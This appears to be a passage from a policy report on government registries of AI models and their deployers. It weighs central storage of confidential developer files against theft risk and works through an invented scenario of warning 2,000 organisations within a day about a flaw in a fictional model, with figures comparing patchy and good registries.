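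Copying developers' confidential files into a government database adds to the risk of theft, because the originals can still be stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance per year of having their file stolen. On average, thieves would take one file every five years. A government database with copies of all ten files and the same 2 per cent chance of a break-in would double the expected number of stolen files. It would also create a 2 per cent chance each year of losing all ten at once. If the chance of a break-in were 1 per cent, the database would still raise the expected number by half.

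Separate files take longer to consult. To find out which models give dangerous help with biology, officials must ask ten developers and then compare tests that may not match. That could take weeks, which is a drawback because officials learn a lot from making such comparisons regularly. In an emergency the delay is shorter, because officials can contact all ten developers at once. If the law gives each developer four hours to open its file, officials can see all ten files within four hours.

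The best compromise is a central database of names, versions, status, fingerprints and contacts, while developers keep the dangerous details themselves. Officials could inspect those details on the developer's premises or through a secure connection that logs each reader. They should keep central copies only of what they need to compare models, such as summary scores.

Even a short central entry can be sensitive once it links to deployers. If someone discovers a fault in a model, a hacker could use a list of the hospitals running the affected version to find targets. The registry could show the public which model a hospital uses and keep the exact version and the technical contact in the regulator's layer.

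### Reaching every deployer within a day

At nine o'clock on a Tuesday, a researcher reports that a carefully worded message makes Tamar 3, an invented model, reveal documents that other people have pasted into the same service. In this example, 2,000 organisations use the model. Of these, 1,100 have an account with the developer or a cloud company, 600 use it inside another firm's product and 300 run downloaded copies. The country has a central registry of models, linked by model identifiers to deployment registries for health, finance and local government. The response might go as follows:

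1. By ten o'clock, the regulator has found the affected versions in the model registry and called the developer's emergency contact.
2. By noon, the developer has blocked the fault on its own servers. It and the cloud companies write to their customers.
3. In the afternoon, suppliers whose products contain Tamar 3 warn their own customers. The regulator searches the deployment registries and sends the same warning to every contact it finds.
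4. In the evening, staff phone organisations that haven't replied, starting with hospitals and benefit offices.

Blocking the fault centrally protects the 1,100 account holders and probably many of the 600, even before they read the warning. They still need the warning, because documents may already have leaked and they may have to tell the people affected. The 300 with downloaded copies must fix the fault themselves.

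The number of organisations the warning reaches by nine the next morning depends on the registries. This example assumes that companies reach 95 per cent of account holders, 70 per cent of those using another firm's product and none of those with downloaded copies. With patchy deployment registries, 60 per cent of organisations have filed, 80 per cent of those entries name the right model and 90 per cent of the contacts answer, so the regulator reaches 43 per cent of organisations. With good registries, those figures are 90, 95 and 95 per cent, and the regulator reaches 81 per cent.

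| How organisations use the model | Total | Reached by companies alone | With patchy registries | With good registries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with developer or cloud company | 1,100 | 1,045 | 1,069 | 1,090 |
| Inside another firm's product | 600 | 420 | 498 | 566 |
| Downloaded copy | 300 | 0 | 130 | 244 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,465 | 1,697 | 1,900 |

Companies can reach most account holders through their own customer lists, and a registry that held only models would add no deployers to the first column. Deployment registries add few account holders, but they are the only way to reach anyone with a downloaded copy. The figures are based on the assumption that an organisation is equally likely to answer the regulator whether or not it answered its supplier. In practice, an organisation that ignores its supplier's emails has probably neglected its registry entry too, so the gains in the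 first two rows would be smaller.

A law could require the developer to forward the regulator's warning to its customers and report how many have confirmed receipt. The developer wouldn't have to give the government its customer list, which it will regard as a commercial secret. Suppliers could do the same for their products if their contracts require them to know which model those products use.

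China's two layers come closest to this design. Its local offices could look for registered apps that call Tamar 3, but they would miss a hospital that uses the model only for its own staff. The EU could contact the developer quickly but would have to rely on companies' customer lists for almost everything else.

Even with good registries, 100 organisations still haven't been warned after a day. Some are registered, but their contact didn't answer, and staff can send someone to their offices on Wednesday. The rest have no entry or one that lists the wrong model, so the regulator can find them only through a public announcement, a search of invoices or the complaints that follow.
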